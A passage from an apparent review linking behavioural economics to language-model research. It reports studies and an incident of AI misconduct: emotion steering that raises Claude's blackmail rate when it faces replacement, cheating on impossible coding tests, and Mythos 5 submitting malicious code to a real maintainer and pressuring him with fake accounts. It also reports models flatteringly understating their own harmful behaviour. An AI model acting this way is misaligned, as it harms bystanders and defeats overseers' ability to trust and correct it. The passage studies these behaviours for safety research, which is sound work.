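where X is the agent's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The θs are weights, and θ_a measures altruism. Separate parameters allow the agent to discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, repeat its last move, or choose at random.

The models also answered 15 sets of questions about dividing money and protecting the environment, ten of them established tests and five designed by the researchers. When given no instructions about what to value, the models appeared from their answers to care about the other person's money as much as their own, with θ_a near 0.5. In the games, θ_a was close to zero. For example, an agent might choose between taking 12 and leaving its partner 4, or taking 9 each. If money is all that matters, an agent with θ_a = 0.5 values these options at 8 and 9 and splits evenly, while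 one with θ_a = 0 takes the 12. Utilities fitted to the answers therefore predicted that the models would earn less in the games than they did. Poor planning doesn't explain the discrepancy, because it remained in the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for.

Predictions from one game to another worked much better. For these tests, Abels and colleagues gave the models personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment. A utility function and decision parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a benchmark that used the persona's instructions and assumed perfect play. This is the best evidence that a fitted function can carry over to a new task, but the prompts used the same persona in both games, and the models always chose a number from 0 to 10. Even so, for models told to care only about the environment, the average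 fitted weight on the environment was 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.423 in the game about a shared resource.

### Actions that follow the cue

Some behavior of language-model agents looks more like an override than like any of these preferences. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through tasks in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and in an online shop. They replaced the task description with the meaningless string "xxxx" and kept everything else, including the record of the agent's actions. The agent could either act or ask what the task was.

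Most of the models usually acted even though the task was missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3 percent of responses in ALFWorld (a simulated household), 94.6 percent in the shop, and 36.7 percent in ScienceWorld. Some responses noted that the task was missing and then carried on. How often a model acted depended on whether the situation suggested a next step. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf has an obvious next step. GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7 percent of the time in states like that, compared with 28.9 percent in states that left a choice open.

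An agent that acts without instructions may still have weighed its options. Someone who finds a colleague standing at a shelf with a book might reasonably guess that the book belongs there, and the experiment didn't penalize wrong guesses. The results of a second test are harder to explain this way. Liu and colleagues gave smaller models a complete new task for which the next action from the original task was wrong, and measured how often they took that action anyway. The rate generally rose as the models received more training on recorded examples. In one case, the model correctly restated that it should put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

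Their explanation resembles shard theory's account of how training forms shards. In a recorded example, a model can predict the next action by checking the task or by following the usual sequence of steps, and training rewards both equally. During training, the models' attention shifted away from the words of the task and toward their current surroundings. When the researchers added a penalty for ignoring a change of task, one model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 47.6 percent of unfamiliar tasks, up from 42.5 percent. Training can therefore strengthen the goal's influence, which suggests that the cue's control is a matter of degree.

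These results don't establish an override in the strict sense, because Liu and colleagues didn't vary the penalty for the wrong action. If a large enough penalty in the prompt would stop the agent from putting the phone in the drawer, its behavior would be better described as a strong preference for the usual next step. None of the studies of fitted utilities let a model prepare in one context for its preferences in another, so even where u(c, s) fits a model's choices well, they can't show whether the model has the foresight that the argument about gathering resources needs.

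## Internal states and self-prediction in language models

A utility function u(c, s) can fit a language model's choices when the state s is just the text in its context. A good fit doesn't show whether the text affects those choices through an internal state that resembles hunger or fear, or whether a model in one state can predict what it would do in another. Researchers have studied the first question by measuring and altering models' internal activity, and the second by comparing models' predictions of their own behavior with what they then do.

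### Emotion vectors in Claude

The easiest way to put a model into something like an emotional state is to give it emotional text. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that traumatic stories raised ChatGPT-4's self-reported anxiety, and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its starting level. But anxious words tend to follow traumatic stories, so a model that has learned to continue text might report anxiety for that reason alone. Reports of anxiety also don't show whether the model would choose differently. According to *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), most earlier work on decisions told the model to "feel" an emotion or added a short emotional sentence to its instructions. Telling a model to feel angry also suggests how it should behave.

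Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) avoided this problem by changing a model's internal activity directly. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity that is stronger when the text involves that emotion. The pattern doesn't depend on emotional words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector was more active than when the dose was 1,000 mg.

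Researchers can then steer the model by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs, or subtracting one. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. They then steered the model only while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another would be chosen over it about 77 percent of the time.

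This experiment shows that the vectors affect preferences, but it is a poor model of hunger. The researchers attached the emotion to certain options, whereas a hungry shopper is equally hungry whichever item she looks at. In Rick and Loewenstein's terms, the manipulation is closer to an emotion a person expects from an outcome than to one she feels while choosing.

A second experiment is a closer parallel, because the steering continued throughout the task. The model played a company's email assistant. It learned from the emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. The table shows how often the model tried to blackmail him when the steering was 5 percent of the typical size of the model's activity.

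| Steering | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, which suggests that not just any disturbance or unpleasant emotion would have had the same effect. The experiment is limited by its use of an earlier version of the model. The finished version treated the scenario as a possible test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

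Anger had a less regular effect. A little steering toward "angry" raised the rate of blackmail, but stronger steering lowered it. At the strongest setting, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Loewenstein similarly expected people's behavior to stop serving any plan when a visceral factor becomes extreme. But steering that strong may instead impair the model's reasoning.

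Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5 percent of attempts with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70 percent with strong steering toward it. In one task, which asked for an impossibly fast way to add up a list, the model cheated 30 percent of the time without steering and every time with moderate steering toward "desperate". The example that the researchers print contains no emotional language, so the model could cheat under this steering without sounding desperate.

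### How desperation compares with hunger

The "desperate" vector changes which actions the model takes, which is one of the two defining features of a visceral factor. The experiments can't show whether the vector raises the value of blackmail or overrides the model's comparison of options, because the researchers didn't vary what the model stood to lose from blackmail while steering it.

The vector's activity also changes with circumstances. In a run without steering, it rose as the model's programs kept failing the tests, stayed high while the model considered cheating, and fell once a dishonest solution passed. In another session, it rose when the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget with work still to do. Its rise under frustration and fall after success resemble a drive such as hunger, which eating reduces.

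Hunger lasts even when a person is thinking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted like this in the model's activity. The emotion vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the phrase the model was reading or about to write. The researchers also trained a detector to identify emotions that a character felt but didn't express. It worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The model could still keep track of an emotion by looking back at earlier text.

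In ordinary use, the context determines how active the "desperate" vector is, so this activity adds no information to the context, though it might still be a useful summary. If very different texts that produced the same activity also led to the same rate of blackmail, one number could summarize a long history, as the stock of past smoking does in Becker and Murphy's model. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each and found more blackmail in versions with higher "desperate" activity, but the relationship was imperfect. The six versions are also too similar to show whether the pattern holds across very different texts.

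Loewenstein also defines visceral factors as feeling good or bad in themselves, and none of this evidence establishes that a model's internal states do. Sofroniew and colleagues write that their results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience. Researchers who use hedonic terms are often similarly cautious. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues, who set out to measure models' "experienced utility" but called the results "functional pleasure and pain" and took no position on conscious experience.

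*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for attributing such a functional state to a model:

- whether several measures of the state agree
- whether the state predicts behavior outside the setting that induced it
- for a model that developers have trained to shift its state, whether it still differs from the original model when both have the same conversation history

The "desperate" vector does fairly well on the second test because the researchers derived it from stories and it also affected programming. But a system could pass all three tests without feeling anything.

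Choices could be a partial substitute. A person will give something up to end her hunger, and researchers could similarly let a steered model give up part of a task's reward to stop the steering. If the model accepted when steered toward "desperate" but not when steered toward "happy", it would at least be acting to escape the desperate state. That would help settle whether an agent with foresight would seek out or avoid situations that trigger the state, though it wouldn't show that the state feels bad.

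### Forecasts of their own behavior

Research on whether language models can predict themselves usually starts from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict properties of their own answers. They interpreted the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to facts about itself, partly because a model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the first one's answers did. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that this advantage might come from differences between the two models, such as their training data, rather than introspection.

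Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a stricter comparison and a wider range of behavior. They measured how 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, behaved in nine sets of tests, including some in which the models acted as agents. Each set had many conditions. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and each condition was a different school or university subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

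| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, with its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
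| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

With only a description to go on, the models' predictions about themselves were almost useless. Providing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the researchers asked about AI agents in general. The predictions seem to reflect some information about how AI systems tend to behave, but little about how each model differs. Larger and newer models weren't detectably better at predicting themselves.

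Poor self-prediction is unsurprising on some tests, because all the models behaved alike and there was little model-specific behavior to predict. But in tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, up to 97 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the models still predicted it poorly. The agentic tests were demanding, because the models had to forecast a long interaction from only its opening. In one set of agentic tests, which covered harmful behavior such as blackmail, the best way to predict a model's behavior was to run it in similar invented scenarios and observe what it did. These observations had a correlation of 0.56 with its actual behavior, compared with 0.18 for the model's own predictions from the real openings.

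The errors also tended to understate harmful behavior. Where a high rate meant harmful behavior, models predicting from a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The largest underestimate was on PropensityBench, an agentic test of dangerous behavior, where models' predictions were an average of 42 points below their actual rates.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior, which improved their predictions only for the kind of behavior in the records. The training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

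### The attack on a software maintainer

In a real incident in July 2026, a model's actions did not match its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

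During the attack, the model wrote that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made as many as 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then gave the model the same edited summary and either let it resume the task, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

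After about four edits, the model said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Five of the six other models also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

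The model's attacks depended more on instructions and obstacles than a fixed response to a cue would, although they resembled an override in that information about harm didn't change them. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. In 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60 percent of the time. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. This behavior fits better with a preference that puts great weight on finishing the task and little on harm to a stranger, or with a mistaken belief, while working, that the stranger isn't real, than with an override.

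Järviniemi and colleagues favor a belief-based explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than any other model they tested. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, but a human programmer might equally well have written those instructions. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also gave that answer more often the further it got into the task, although the evidence didn't justify the change.

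The incident is closer to what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "knowing-doing gap" than to the hot-cold empathy gap. That book chapter gives the example of models that can predict an opponent's next move in a game but fail to adapt their own play to it. Working on the task could count as the hot state and answering a question as the cold one, but the researchers asked the model whether an attack would do harm, not what the model would do. Its answer wasn't a prediction of its own behavior, just as a smoker who says that cigarettes are harmful and then lights one hasn't mispredicted anything.

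It also differs from the case of Charlie T, who knew at the time that he was making a mistake. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and that reasoning often came with a statement that the targets were simulated. In the other runs, harm apparently never came up. That is more like Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which a person never properly considers the alternative. However, these figures rely on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what affects their actions.

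Test awareness could also explain some of the gap. A model asked directly whether an attack is allowed may infer that its ethics are being tested and answer more carefully. While working through the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it said 45 percent of the time that it was an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models attacked less and suspected a test more often, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being tested.

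### Testing for projection bias

Projection bias skews forecasts toward the forecaster's present state, so testing for it requires forecasts made in at least two states. None of these studies does this. Sofroniew and colleagues changed the model's state but didn't ask for forecasts. Järviniemi and colleagues asked for judgments of harm instead of forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar did ask for forecasts, but without varying any emotional state.

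Projection bias may not be enough to explain why the models understate their own harmful behavior. They made their forecasts while answering questions without pressure, and projecting that condition would lead them to understate what they do under pressure. But people also project their states onto others, as the exercisers did when they imagined the stranded hikers, so the same bias would be expected to affect the models' forecasts about others too.

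A model with projection bias should understate the harmful behavior of AI agents in general about as much as its own. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested rated themselves more favorably than they rated a generic agent, and predicted higher scores for themselves on tests of ability. Flattery accounts for both results, which projection bias does not explain.

A proper test could use Claude's blackmail rates, which were 0 percent when it was steered toward "calm" and 72 percent when it was steered toward "desperate". Researchers would steer the model into one state, describe both states to it, and ask how often it would blackmail someone in each. If the bias were α = 0.4, a value invented for illustration, a calm model should predict 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 43 percent for the desperate state, and a desperate model should predict 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 72 ≈ 29 percent for the calm one.

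| Explanation | Calm, predicting calm | Calm, predicting desperate | Desperate, predicting calm | Desperate, predicting desperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate forecasts | 0% | 72% | 0% | 72% |
| Projection bias | 0% | 43% | 29% | 72% |
| Flat denial | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| General knowledge of AI systems | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Test awareness would instead make both the forecasts and the behavior depend on how much the situation looks like a test.

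Role-play is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. A model steered toward "desperate" might write as a desperate character would, and such a character might predict blackmail in every state. The model's forecast for the calm state would then be too high, as projection bias implies. Researchers could check for this by asking the steered model to estimate something unrelated, such as how often shoppers return a coat. If that estimate rose too, the steering would have changed more than the model's view of its own future behavior.

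Projection bias also implies that forecasts are right when the present and future states match. The models that Blandfort and Pawar studied may not forecast correctly even then, since their predictions from a description barely tracked their behavior.
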